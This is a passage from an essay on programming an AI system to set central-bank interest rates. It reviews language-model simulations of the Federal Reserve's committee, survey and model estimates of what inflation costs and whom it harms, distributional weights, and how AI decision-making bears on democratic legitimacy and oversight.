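This only works if the designer knows what the committee expected. A committee that thought inflation would soon fall by itself might choose A even if it cared little about output. Its members' statements can help separate their expectations from their priorities. *Taking the Fed at its Word* (Shapiro and Wilson, 2022) used text analysis to estimate central banks' objectives. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) cites that work among several attempts to measure policymakers' leanings from their words.

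Helm and Dassori built a language-model imitation of each of seventeen Fed policymakers from their speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts. They ranked the imitations by their answers to questions, from hawks, who worry more about inflation, to doves, who favour lower interest rates, and compared the ranking with the members' reputations. Rankings based on questions about how a member ranks the Fed's goals matched those reputations better than rankings based on questions about timing and tactics. The match from any single question was weak, at 0.30 for goals and 0.16 for timing and tactics on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, but it suggests that members reveal in what they say how differently they weigh the goals.

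An estimate of this kind describes the weight a committee used. The estimate would be the same if the committee had inherited that weight from its predecessors or adopted it under political pressure.

### Simulated committees

Several research groups have simulated whole meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the twelve voting members who set the Fed's interest rate. In these simulations, each member is a language model given a description of the person or outlook it should imitate.

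The weight on inflation is then expressed in words. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) uses seven agents: two hawks, two doves and three neutral. The instructions describe the strongest hawk as someone who "prioritizes controlling inflation". They contain no λ, but the designers still decided how many agents would put inflation first.

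*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller committee of three agents, each representing one type of past FOMC member. Another agent uses market prices to work out which decision investors expect, and a further one proposes three options. The committee debates the options and votes. The best version correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024 (93.75 percent), while always predicting no change would have been right nine times. The agents could also see the odds implied by market prices and the interest rates that the real policymakers had said they expected, which made the task much easier.

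The most thorough test is of *FOMC In Silico*, a simulation that Tara Sinclair built with Sophia Kazinnik. Each of its twelve agents has a committee member's biography and recent statements. The agents receive the economic data available at the time, discuss them in two rounds and vote on the chair's proposed rate. In the latest version, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. The simulated rate differed from the actual rate by 0.083 percentage points on average, and the simulation correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change in 91 percent of meetings.

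The simulation started each meeting from the actual interest rate and the Fed's actual previous statement, so its mistakes could not build up from one meeting to the next. Holm-Hadulla (2026) reviewed an earlier version in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* and noted that accuracy was much lower in a test without these actual starting points. He also pointed out that central banks make decisions beyond setting an interest rate, such as what to tell the public about future rates.

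Kazinnik and Sinclair then changed the committee's members while keeping the economic data the same. They invented a downturn in which unemployment rises to 5.4 percent while inflation stays above 3 percent, so the committee faces a choice much like the one between A and B. With its actual members, the committee cut its rate by 0.66 percentage points over four meetings. With four historical hawks in place of sitting members, it raised the rate by 0.43 points, and with four doves it cut by 1.24 points.

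Changing the committee's formal mandate had far less effect. Telling the agents to pursue only low inflation during the surge of 2021 and 2022 raised the rate by about 0.06 points per meeting. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the effect of new members accumulated over four meetings and the effect of the mandate did not. Still, it suggests that a simulated committee's weights depend mostly on its members' biographies, so editing only the stated goal will leave them largely unchanged.

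### Whether the models already knew the answers

If a language model's training data cover a past meeting, the model could appear to predict a decision that it is only recalling. FedSight AI uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, after several of the sixteen test meetings. Hou and colleagues reply that their agents reason from data available at the time and do better than models that rely on training alone. This improvement shows that the data and the debate help, but it does not rule out recall.

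To test whether the simulation relied on memory, Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the same model what the Fed had decided at each meeting, without giving it any data. It gave the correct rate change in 97.2 percent of cases. But nine of the simulation's ten largest errors came at meetings whose decisions the model could recall correctly. The simulation's average error was also similar before and after the training cutoff, at 0.082 and 0.091 percentage points. Only 22 meetings fall after the cutoff, but the evidence suggests that the simulation mostly does not rely on remembered decisions.

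Forecasts made before a meeting are a cleaner test, but few exist so far. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions of a rate cut at that month's meeting and a rise in June. The Fed left its rate unchanged both times. Kazinnik and Sinclair have since corrected the program, and it now gets both meetings right, but it produced those results after the meetings had taken place.

Helm and Dassori's results are more discouraging. An index based on their imitations correctly classified 69 percent of decisions from 2022 to 2025, while repeating the previous decision would have scored 78 percent. For meetings after the training cutoff, the index did no better than always predicting no change. The results also show how easily future information can enter such a test. The Fed publishes its transcripts about five years late, and when Helm and Dassori let the imitations use each transcript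 from the date of the meeting, accuracy rose to 75 percent.

### Political pressure

The quadratic loss has no term for a central bank's independence from politicians, but a simulation of its committee can include a threat to that independence. In the first version of *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) modelled the July 2025 meeting with and without political pressure for lower rates. They built the pressure into the rules by tilting the chair's proposal towards a lower rate and making it easier for members to dissent in that direction. At least one member then dissented in 88 percent of the simulated meetings, which is unsurprising given those rules, but the average rate fell only from 4.42 to 4.38 percent.

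The 2026 version separates private from public pressure. The President demands a rate one percentage point below the current one. When he influences only the chair, the other members vote the proposal down, and the rate ends up at 3.80 percent, compared with 3.81 percent without any pressure. The voting rule explains much of this result, because it replaces a failed proposal with the middle of the members' preferred rates.

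When every member hears about the demand, the rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points, although the message contains no economic news. A public demand for a higher rate raises it by about as much. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can stop a chair who has given in to the President, but not pressure that changes what the members themselves want. They see a parallel in President Nixon's campaign against the Fed chair Arthur Burns before the 1972 election. Real committees may well respond this way, but language models may also drift towards any number that their instructions emphasise, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

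### Predicting a vote and justifying it

Blockworks' *SimFOMC* argues that a language model that can reliably predict what people will do can also do their jobs, and that by this measure Kazinnik and Sinclair's system is ready to replace the Fed. Sinclair herself compares the system to a flight simulator, according to George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*.

The argument would work if the committee's past decisions were the standard of a good decision. An accurate simulation reproduces the weights behind those decisions. If the Fed has given unemployment too little weight for twenty years, the most accurate simulation will also give it too little weight, and correcting this would lower its accuracy score.

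In September 2022, the Fed raised its rate to about 3.1 percent, while the simulated committee chose 2.6 percent. The test scores this difference as one of the simulation's largest errors. Someone who believes the Fed raised rates too quickly that year could say the simulation made the better choice, and the accuracy score could not prove them wrong.

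## What inflation costs the public, and who bears it

Whether the Fed raised interest rates too quickly in 2022 depends partly on how much harm inflation was doing. Anyone who programmed a computer to set rates would need a figure for that harm, because it determines how much unemployment is worth accepting to bring inflation down. Economists have estimated it from people's cash holdings, shop prices, happiness surveys and workers' answers to questions about their pay. Their estimates range from close to nothing to more than 3 percent of a year's consumption, depending on the method and whose losses they count.

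### Cash and prices

The oldest of these methods requires no survey. Inflation acts as a tax on cash because cash loses value while people hold it, so they hold less and put up with inconveniences such as extra trips to the bank. Martin Bailey worked out how to value this inconvenience in 1956, and other economists later returned to the question, including Robert Lucas in 2000.

Suppose a household would keep $3,000 in cash if doing so cost nothing, but keeps only $2,000 when inflation reduces the value of cash by 10 percent a year. The convenience of each dollar it gives up ranges from almost nothing for the first to almost 10 cents a year for the last, since the household would have kept any dollar worth more than that. The average is about 5 cents across the $1,000, so inflation costs this household roughly $50 a year in lost convenience.

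The remaining $2,000 also loses about $200 of its buying power each year. The method leaves out this loss because the issuer of the money gains what the household loses. In a comment published with *Why Do We Dislike Inflation?* (Stantcheva, 2024), the economist Carola Binder calls the costs measured this way surprisingly small. Small costs are to be expected, because the method counts only the trouble of managing with less cash.

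Inflation also wastes resources when some firms change their prices before others, as with the two bakeries described earlier. *The Misallocation Costs of Inflation* (2026) estimates this waste from the individual prices behind Britain's consumer price index. It puts the best inflation rate at 1.8 percent, and estimates that British productivity falls by about 1 percent when inflation is 8 percentage points above or below that rate. Shoppers could not report this loss in a survey, because nobody sees the goods that the economy failed to produce.

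### Asking people

Happiness surveys can pick up anything that affects how people feel. Researchers compare how satisfied people say they are in places and years with different rates of inflation and unemployment, as Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald did in 2001. If average satisfaction were 0.01 points lower for each extra percentage point of inflation and 0.02 points lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment, then one percentage point of unemployment would do as much harm as two of inflation.

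Respondents don't need to know any economics, or even to be thinking about inflation, so the questions are unlikely to lead them. But the method produces only a total, which does not separate worry from lost income. The ratio also cannot be used directly in the central bank's loss function. The function squares each deviation from target, so the rate at which it trades inflation against output changes as either one moves further from its target.

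In a study published in 1997, Robert Shiller asked people in the United States, Germany and Brazil why they disliked inflation, which was then an unusual step for an economist. Most believed that their incomes did not keep up with prices. He also asked them to choose between ten years with inflation of 2 percent a year and unemployment of 9 percent, and ten years with inflation of 10 percent a month and unemployment of 3 percent. People said they preferred the first. But inflation of 10 percent a month compounds to more than 200 percent a year, and Binder suspects that the choice was too extreme to be useful. Someone who would accept high unemployment to avoid inflation that high might not accept it to bring inflation down from 5 percent to 3.

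Stantcheva put similar questions to Americans in December 2023 and January 2024. One survey gave 1,500 people a set of answers to choose from, and another let 504 people answer in their own words. In the first survey, 81 percent said prices rise faster than wages. About half thought inflation raises their employer's profits without making the employer feel any need to raise their pay. Two-thirds believed better-paid people's wages rise faster than their own, and 70 percent said they would have felt less stressed if inflation had been lower.

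Lost buying power does not explain all of this dislike. A third of respondents said they would be less satisfied with their job if their pay rose exactly as much as prices. The household model described earlier would record no loss for them. They may mind because they see a raise as a reward for good work, and a raise that only covers higher prices gives them no reward. Among respondents who had received a raise, about twice as many attributed it mainly to their own performance as to inflation.

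Binder warns that surveys like this can exaggerate the public's concern about inflation. Stantcheva's respondents had answered a long series of questions about inflation before they ranked the country's problems, and a third of them put it first among economic issues. A survey about health care might have produced a different ranking. Binder also points out that people who say they would be less stressed with lower inflation are probably imagining that nothing else would change, but bringing inflation down may put some of them out of work.

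Stantcheva's results explain what people dislike about inflation, but they do not provide a figure for its cost that a designer could compare with the cost of a percentage point of unemployment.

### What workers would give up to avoid a fight

*Why Do Workers Dislike Inflation?* (2024), by Guerreiro, Hazell and colleagues, puts a price on one burden of inflation. Employers do not automatically raise pay when prices rise, so workers have to ask for more, take part in union action or look for another job. The researchers call these actions conflict. In February and March 2024, they surveyed 3,000 American employees aged 22 to 60. Each worker first said how large a raise she could get over the next year if she did everything she could. She then saw a list of smaller raises, in steps of half a percentage point, that her employer might offer without conflict, and said which she would accept.

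The median worker would give up 1.75 percent of her pay to avoid a fight with her employer, accepting a 2.25 percent raise when she could get 4 percent by fighting. More than 15 percent of workers would give up at least 4 percent of their pay, while 11 percent would fight no matter what the employer offered. These are answers to hypothetical questions, but workers who would give up more to avoid conflict were also less likely to have sought a raise in 2023. American unions, which do some of the fighting for their members, generally charge them between 1 and 2 percent of their wages.

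Wage statistics don't capture this burden. If inflation leads the employer to offer the same worker a raise of slightly less than 2.25 percent, she will fight and get 4 percent. The statistics will show that her pay kept up with prices, although the extra pay barely makes up for the fight. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore measure the harm by how far real pay would have fallen if workers had fought no more often than usual.

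They built the survey answers into a model of how wages are set and simulated a burst of inflation that begins four percentage points above normal and fades over about two years. In the simulation, workers lose the equivalent of 3.31 percent of one year's consumption, with lower real wages accounting for 1.16 points and conflict for 2.15. Workers in the survey expected their employers to offer raises only 0.05 points larger for each extra point of inflation. If employers are more generous, the total loss is smaller, but conflict still makes up the same share of it.

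Pilossoph, Ryngaert and Wedewer (2026), in *The Search Costs of Inflation in the Labor Market*, also count the effort of seeking a raise, using a model in which workers look for offers from other firms. In the model, an inflation shock as large as the one during the pandemic costs the average worker 0.44 percent of consumption. But firms gain from paying lower real wages, and some of the workers who change jobs become more productive. With those gains included, the net cost to society is close to zero.

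### Why the answers differ

Some of the percentages measure different things. Guerreiro and colleagues' figure of 3.31 percent is a one-time loss from a temporary burst of inflation, stated as a share of one year's consumption. Studies of permanently higher inflation usually state the loss as a permanent cut in consumption. A loss of 1 percent every year adds up to more than a single loss of 3 percent within four years, so a designer who copied both figures into one formula could rank the harms in the wrong order.

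The methods also differ in whose losses they count. When pay falls behind prices, workers lose and employers gain. Researchers who study workers record a loss, but those who add up the whole economy may record none, just as the cash method leaves out the household's $200. A designer choosing between the two results has to decide whether it matters who ends up with the money.

Some people hardly appear in these measures. A retired man on a fixed pension has no employer to argue with, so Guerreiro and colleagues did not survey him. If he keeps little cash, the cash method gives him almost no loss. He might tell Stantcheva that he is worried and has stopped buying meat, but his answer would not put an amount of money on his loss. A designer also could not simply add the different estimates together, because they overlap. For instance, a worker's dread of asking for a raise would both lower her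 score in a happiness survey and increase what she would give up to avoid asking.

### Whether a mistaken belief should count

Many economists think the public's dislike of inflation rests partly on an error. They usually argue that wages generally catch up with prices, so inflation does not make workers much poorer. Gregory Mankiw, commenting on Shiller's survey in 1997, called the belief that it does the "inflation fallacy".

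The public may be less mistaken than it seems. According to a summary of Stantcheva's paper, American prices rose by 3.4 percent in 2023 and average hourly wages by 4.1 percent, which appears to refute the 81 percent who thought prices rise faster than wages. But in a discussion of the paper by economists, Steven Davis calculated that the median real wage fell by 3.3 percent between the third quarter of 2020 and the end of 2022, and was still 1.2 percent down in the third quarter of 2023. People who compared their pay with what it had bought before the surge could correctly say they were poorer.

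The official index may also understate the inflation that poorer households experience, because they spend more of their income on food, fuel and rent. Stantcheva gave this as a reason for caution in the podcast *What do Americans think about inflation?* (Eberly, Harris and colleagues, 2024), saying she would be "very hard pressed to say someone is wrong" without being sure of the right answer herself.

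Other beliefs are harder to defend. Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed debt, yet 44 percent of respondents with incomes below $40,000 said it had increased the real value of what they owed. Suppose one of them loses sleep because he believes this about his fixed-rate mortgage. His lost sleep is a real harm from inflation, but the increase in his debt is imaginary. A researcher who only asked him how much worse off he was would count both.

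Counting the lost sleep also creates a problem, because if distress counts whatever its cause, a politician who frightens people about prices increases the measured cost of inflation. A program that minimises this cost would respond by raising interest rates, which could put other people out of work. It would be better to explain to the man how his mortgage works, though Stantcheva doubts that explanations would change many minds while people feel the loss so sharply.

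A central bank needs to know about the public's mistaken beliefs because people act on them. Yuriy Gorodnichenko, who also commented on Stantcheva's paper, cites an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen households information about inflation. Households that came to expect higher inflation spent less on durable goods, even though buying early would have saved them money if prices then rose. A forecasting model that assumed people understood inflation as economists do would get their spending wrong. The central bank can include false beliefs as data in its forecasting model without treating them as a reason to change policy.

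### The political cost

In a 1989 textbook, Olivier Blanchard and Stanley Fischer wrote that economists usually gave policymakers objective functions that put more weight on inflation than its known effects justified. They thought this probably reflected "the heavy political costs of high inflation".

When Stantcheva asked respondents whom they felt angry at after seeing higher prices in a shop, 37 percent named the government. About seven in ten believed that inflation makes a country less politically stable. But whom people blame also depends on their party. Asked what causes high inflation, 24 percent of Republicans named President Biden or his administration, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) compared how more than 10,000 American households and 100 academic experts explained inflation, and found that the households often gave politically charged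 explanations. A designer who used public anger to measure the harm from inflation would partly be measuring dislike of the party in power. The surveys also cannot show how many votes a government loses because of inflation, since people may be angry about prices and still vote for their usual party.

The priority people give to inflation also changes with their recent experience. In the first Gallup poll, in 1935, Americans named the country's biggest problem. Unemployment was among the top answers, and inflation did not make the top twenty. In 2019, after years of low inflation, the Fed held public meetings called Fed Listens, where people talked more about jobs than about prices. The following year, the Fed changed its strategy and promised to let inflation run moderately above 2 percent for a time after it had been too low. Binder argues that this made the Fed slow to raise interest rates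 in 2021.

An AI system that took its weights from the 2019 public meetings might have made the same mistake, while one that took them from Stantcheva's survey might be too slow to help the unemployed in the next recession.

Gorodnichenko draws a bolder conclusion, that the public's strong dislike of inflation supports giving it a high weight in policy. Economic theory, he writes, often implies that a central bank should weight inflation at least 100 times as heavily as the output gap, which corresponds to a λ of 0.01 or less in the loss function described earlier. Many economists find this hard to accept and use equal weights. But when Stantcheva asked people directly about inflation and unemployment, the most popular answer, at 41 percent, was to give them equal priority. That answer does not determine λ either, because respondents did not say how many points of unemployment they would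 treat as equal to a point of inflation.

### Who loses most

Low-income Americans report the greatest hardship. Among Stantcheva's respondents with incomes below $40,000, about 56 percent had put off buying essential goods because of inflation and 71 percent found it harder to pay their regular bills. People with incomes above $125,000 reported these problems much less often. Inflation can also threaten poorer workers' jobs. According to *Who's at Risk?* (2025), firms facing rising costs often lay off their less skilled workers.

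Studies of pay suggest the opposite. In the model that Pilossoph and colleagues use, workers at the top of the wage distribution lose over six times as much as those at the bottom. Guerreiro and colleagues cite research showing that poorer American workers had stronger real wage growth during the inflation that followed the pandemic. Both accounts could be right. A cleaner's pay may rise faster than a lawyer's, but the cleaner may still have more trouble paying for food because she had no savings when prices went up.

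Central bank policy can also shift income between groups. In *Normative dimensions of central banking* (2017), Dietsch concludes that economists have not settled how ordinary interest-rate policy affects inequality. Lower rates may raise profits more than wages, which favours owners of shares and businesses, but they may also bring unemployed people into work.

Dietsch is more confident that some emergency measures after the 2008 financial crisis increased inequality. In December 2011 and February 2012, for example, the ECB lent money to commercial banks for up to three years at 1 percent. Banks could use it to buy government bonds that paid slightly more and keep the difference at almost no risk. But if credit had become scarce without these loans, the resulting recession might have increased inequality even more. A program designed to weigh inequality would have to estimate what would have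 happened without the loans, which economists dispute.

### Distributional weights

A **distributional weight** is a multiplier that counts a gain or loss more when it falls on a poorer person. A common formula is

*w* = (*M* / *y*)^ε

where *y* is the household's income, *M* is the median income and ε (epsilon) says how quickly the weight falls as income rises. When ε is 0, every dollar counts the same. When ε is 1, a dollar lost by a household on half the median income counts double.

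Suppose a town has three households, with incomes of $25,000, $50,000 and $100,000. With ε at 1, their weights are 2, 1 and ½. The central bank can again choose policy A, which accepts high inflation, or policy B, which brings it down by slowing the economy. Each policy costs the three households a combined $3,000. The losses in the table are invented, and policy A has two versions because the evidence on who suffers most from inflation is mixed.

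| Policy | Loss at $25,000 | Loss at $50,000 | Loss at $100,000 | Total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the richest household loses most | $300 | $800 | $1,900 | $3,000 | $2,350 |
| B | $1,200 | $900 | $900 | $3,000 | $3,750 |
| A, if the poorest household loses most | $1,500 | $900 | $600 | $3,000 | $4,200 |

Without weights, the program would have no basis for choosing between the two policies. With weights, it would choose A if the richest household loses most from inflation and B if the poorest does, so its choice would depend on facts that economists still dispute.

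Somebody also has to choose ε. To spare the poorest household a loss of $1, the program would let the richest lose up to $4 if ε is 1, or up to $16 if ε is 2. Rommeswinkel and Hao pointed out that data on people's choices cannot determine which value to use.

Some calculations include implicit distributional weights. In their basic model, Guerreiro and colleagues average workers' losses as percentages of pay. A $250 loss for a worker earning $25,000 counts the same as a $1,000 loss for one earning $100,000, because each is 1 percent of pay. Each dollar the poorer worker loses therefore counts four times as much, as in the formula when ε is 1. A more general version of the model makes the weighting explicit and gives more weight to workers who consume less than others on the same wage.

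Designers can also account for distribution without giving each household a weight, by having the program maximise total output multiplied by an index of equality that runs from 0 to 1. An economy with output of 100 and equality of 0.5 then scores 50. If a tax raised equality to 0.6 and reduced output to 90, the score would rise to 54 and the program would adopt the tax. It would reject the tax if output fell below about 83. The formula has no explicit weights, but it still determines how much output the program will give up for equality.

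Weights based only on people's income before the loss work badly when some losses are very large. Under such weights, a hundred households on $50,000 that lose $300 each count the same as one household on $50,000 that loses $30,000. This matters in monetary policy because, as Stantcheva says in the Eberly and colleagues podcast, nearly everyone feels the losses from inflation, while the unemployed are a minority with a great deal to gain from finding work. The designer can correct this by adding up changes in the logarithm of income instead of changes in dollars. The single large loss then counts about one and a half times as much as the hundred small ones combined.

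### What weights cannot express

No value of ε can account for the wrong done to people who are singled out. Suppose a government has to take $500 from each of a hundred households in a town where everyone has the same income. It could draw lots, or it could pick a hundred households from a religious minority. Both methods produce the same losses with the same weights, so the weighted total is the same whatever ε is. Most people would call the second method unjust, even if the households could easily afford the money.

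The designer could give losses to the minority a higher weight, and the program would then take the money from other people. But if other people's losses were later given an even higher weight, the program would take the money from the minority again. A constraint against choosing people by religion would prevent this whatever the weights, as long as the program could not select the same families through another variable, such as their neighbourhood.

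Weights also leave out how a loss comes about. A worker's pay may buy $800 less this year because a war has made oil expensive, or because her employer saw a chance to increase profits by refusing raises. She loses the same amount either way, but in the second case she has reason to feel mistreated. About half of Stantcheva's respondents believed that employers behave this way. Some may be wrong about their own employer, but they are complaining about unfair treatment, which a larger weight on their lost income would not address.

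When a central bank deliberately slows the economy to keep prices stable, the people who lose their jobs bear much of the cost, while everyone else benefits. A program that gave their losses a large weight would choose this policy less often. When it did choose the policy, the weight would not settle whether the rest of the public owed these workers compensation, or whether the workers should have had a say in the decision.

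## Public trust and legitimacy

One question about legitimacy is whether people who lose their jobs in a fight against inflation should have had a say in it. A designer who wants an AI system to take account of legitimacy will probably look for something measurable, such as the share of people who say they trust the central bank. But people can trust or distrust a body whether or not it has the right to decide for them.

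### Trust, perceived legitimacy and legitimacy

People trust a central bank when they rely on it without checking its work, and they regard it as legitimate when they believe it has the right to decide. A farmer may trust the bank to bring inflation down and still think that unelected officials have no right to put people out of work. Her brother may accept that parliament gave the bank this power but expect the bank to use it badly.

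Legitimacy does not depend on what people believe. If a government forged an election result and nobody found out, citizens would still wrongly believe it had the right to govern them.

Political scientists often divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished **input legitimacy**, which comes from citizens' influence on a decision, from **output legitimacy**, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt added **throughput legitimacy**, which depends on the process in between, such as whether officials follow fair and open procedures and answer for what they do. When a central bank raises its interest rate, its input legitimacy rests on the elected parliament that wrote its mandate, its throughput legitimacy on the reasons it publishes and the questions its governor answers, and its output legitimacy on whether inflation falls without the rate rise doing too much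 harm.

AI could weaken all of these in the public's eyes, according to *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026). Citizens may doubt that they have any influence over the data and criteria a system uses, may not understand its calculations, and may not believe that it decides better than people do.

### Why a score for legitimacy does not produce it

A designer might respond by adding a term for legitimacy to the system's objective. The system would then choose the interest rate *r* that maximises

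*U*(*r*) + κℓ

where *U*(*r*) is how well the economy does at that rate, ℓ is legitimacy and κ (kappa) is its weight.

If legitimacy depends on who decides and how, then ℓ is the same at 3 percent as at 4 percent, because the same system would choose either rate by the same procedure. The term then adds the same number to every option's score, which doesn't change which option scores highest, however large κ is. It affects the choice only if the designer replaces ℓ with something that varies with the rate, such as the bank's approval in opinion polls, in which case the system optimizes for approval instead of legitimacy.

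A policy can lose its legitimacy without losing public approval. If a group of traders secretly took over the central bank's computer and set the same rate that the lawful committee would have set, prices, jobs and opinion polls would all turn out the same, but the traders would have had no right to set the rate.

The argument has limits, because a designer can use constraints to rule out options that would break the law or exceed the bank's mandate. A system that stays within its authority behaves better than one that does not, but somebody else still has to give it that authority.

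### The example of independent central banks

Independent central banks seem to show that results and a clear mandate can make up for a lack of elections. Their officials are unelected, serve long fixed terms and lose their posts only for serious misconduct. *Central Banks* (van 't Klooster, 2025), a survey of constitutional theory about these institutions, reports that at least 78 national constitutions mention the central bank's status.

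The usual democratic defence of the central bank treats it like any other agency to which politicians delegate a task. Van 't Klooster names Paul Tucker, a former central banker who wrote *Unelected Power* (2018), as a prominent recent defender of this view. On this view, politicians define the goals and the instruments, and officials work out how to reach the goals. Politicians are supposed to make the major choices about who gains and who loses when they delegate the task, which leaves officials with mainly technical questions. Dietsch describes the same arrangement as governments writing the central bank's objective function into its mandate.

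By this standard, an algorithm's decisions might be more legitimate than a committee's. A parliament could write λ, the weight on the output gap, into law, and the program would apply exactly that weight. Voters who disliked the result would know which number to dispute.

But van 't Klooster denies that existing central banks fit Tucker's description. To get from a mandate to a trade in the financial markets, officials have to turn general aims into measurable objectives, choose a strategy, set a rate and decide how to bring it about, and they make important choices at every step. Japanese law, for example, tells the Bank of Japan to pursue price stability and so contribute to the sound development of the economy, which leaves the bank to work out what that means. Among the major central banks, only the Bank of England receives a measurable version of its objective from the government. A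 program that learned its weights from past decisions would learn many choices that no parliament had made.

Van 't Klooster thinks that delegating some important decisions to unelected officials is almost unavoidable and often desirable, and he does not conclude that central bank independence is undemocratic. But he would not give these officials extensive discretion while so much remains unclear, including how well parliaments hold central banks to account and how the banks' committees deliberate.

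Officials also respond to the possibility of losing their powers. Dietsch points out that central bankers whose mandate does not mention employment know that politicians may change the mandate if the bankers neglect high unemployment. A program with a fixed objective would not account for this possibility unless its designers included it.

Financial markets are another source of pressure. The policy that would otherwise serve citizens best may not be the best one once investors around the world react to it. Dietsch argues that this gives markets influence over the central bank that undermines democratic legitimacy. An optimising system that forecasts market reactions would take them as given and adapt its policy to them, so investors would keep their influence even though nobody had decided they should have it.

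Good results matter because they give a parliament a reason to leave the central bank in charge. Suppose a man paints his neighbour's front door without asking, and she likes it enough to ask him to paint her gate too. He now has permission to paint the gate, but he still had no right to paint the door. An AI system with a good record could earn a mandate in the same way, provided that people with the authority to grant one actually do so and can take it back.

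### How people judge decisions made with AI

In April 2019, Starke and Lünich tested how much it matters to people who makes a decision. They gave 572 people a short text about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. Some read that politicians decide, some that an AI system decides alone, and some that the system proposes a budget and politicians approve it. All saw the same chart of the budget, then rated the process and the decision on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how ratings for the two arrangements with AI compared with those for politicians deciding alone.

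| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians approve | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input) | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | no clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Chance of reaching the EU's goals (output) | no clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Agreement with the decision (output) | no clear difference | 0.35 lower |

People agreed less with the same budget when they thought a machine had drawn it up alone, so they were judging more than its contents. The researchers had expected AI to score better than politicians on output, but it scored worse. Politicians also scored low, averaging 1.90 out of 5 for citizens' influence. The participants were volunteers from a German research panel and do not represent the population.

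A later experiment by Lünich and colleagues used a larger and more representative sample. In the summer of 2022, they asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, a council of citizens proposed the sites, and in the other, an AI system did so using data that included local acceptance of wind power. A regional authority made the final decision in both versions.

People rated citizens' influence 0.23 points higher with the council, a small difference (standardised effect 0.12). The researchers found no clear difference in how fair people thought the process was, whether they expected it to reach its goals, or whether they agreed with the decision. Given the margins of error, a difference of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of these. Some participants also read a minister's warning that energy had become a weapon in an economic conflict, but the warning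 did not noticeably change their view of either arrangement.

The study may understate how well AI compares with ordinary planning, since most planning procedures have no citizens' council. It also did not test AI deciding alone, and the researchers collected the answers before ChatGPT came out. Still, it suggests that people are more willing to accept AI in a specific procedure than in the abstract. In another German survey the researchers cite, only about 15 percent favoured using AI in political decisions.

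The answers also show that legitimacy is hard to measure by asking people. Participants' attitudes to wind power were about twice as strong a predictor of how fair they found the process as their trust in politicians was (0.41 against 0.21 on a standardised scale). A designer who used these fairness ratings as a proxy for legitimacy would partly be measuring support for wind power.

In the EU experiment, using an AI system lowered legitimacy ratings, but approval by politicians restored most of the loss. Participants could not tell whether those politicians would study the proposal or sign whatever they received. The quality of human oversight therefore matters, because a government could gain perceived legitimacy by adding a signature that never changes a decision.

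### When nobody can interpret the decision rule

An official who makes an unpopular decision can at least explain it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, written for the central bankers' annual meeting at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents may undermine this ability to explain decisions, which is part of throughput legitimacy.

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one person knows more than another. A man selling a used car, for example, may know that its brakes are worn, while the buyer does not. A mechanic can remedy this by telling the buyer, who will understand because she knows what brakes are.

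Brunnermeier is concerned with what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which one side acts on concepts that the other side does not have. A neural network learns its own way of representing the world, so engineers can record every number inside it and still be unable to explain a complex decision in human terms. An AI agent can also learn how people think and respond, and may then be able to predict them even though they cannot reliably predict it.

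Public trust depends on experts because nobody can check everything personally. A saver cannot audit her bank or test the central bank's forecasts. She relies on experts who can, and on auditors, supervisors and other institutions that give her reason to believe them. This works only if some of those experts understand what they are vouching for. If no expert can interpret an AI agent's decision rule, the saver has nobody to rely on. Nobody could verify the agent's goals from outside either, so the wrong goals might go unnoticed.

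Brunnermeier is mainly worried about AI agents that trade in financial markets. A central bank uses market prices to learn what investors expect, and it influences those expectations by talking about its plans. If agents that nobody understood set the prices, the prices would be harder to interpret, and the agents might exploit the bank's statements. He suggests that central banks adopt simpler and stricter rules, stop being deliberately vague, and communicate less transparently.

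If a central bank says less so that AI agents cannot exploit its words, the public also learns less about its reasons. The problem would be greater if the bank used such an agent to set its own interest rate, because the governor would have to defend to parliament a decision she could not interpret herself.

Brunnermeier calls his proposals speculative and thinks AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh these risks. In places he writes as if people could not understand the agents even in principle, which is more than the evidence shows, though elsewhere in the paper he says explainability is a matter of degree. People do not fully know their own reasons either, but a committee member shares her listeners' concepts, so they can question her and often notice when her explanation makes no sense.

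### A rule trained to win votes

People who cannot follow a system's reasoning can still judge its results. A designer might therefore let the public vote on a system's policies and train the system to win their votes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at DeepMind, an AI company, tried this with an investment game.

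In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. One player receives ten coins, and the others receive ten or fewer. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and gives 5. The other three players have 4 coins each; two of them give 2 each, and the third gives nothing. The fund grows from 9 coins to 14.4. The table shows what each player would get back under the three standard rules that the researchers used for comparison.

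| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player, who gave 5 | Each player who gave 2 | Player who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| By the number of coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| By the fraction of their own coins that players gave | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |

Equal division rewards players who give nothing, and when the researchers tried it, people gave less as the game went on. The second rule preserves the rich player's advantage. The third rewards people for what they give relative to what they have, but the rich player gets back less than she puts in. Under that rule, poorer players quickly learned to give more, while the rich player did not.

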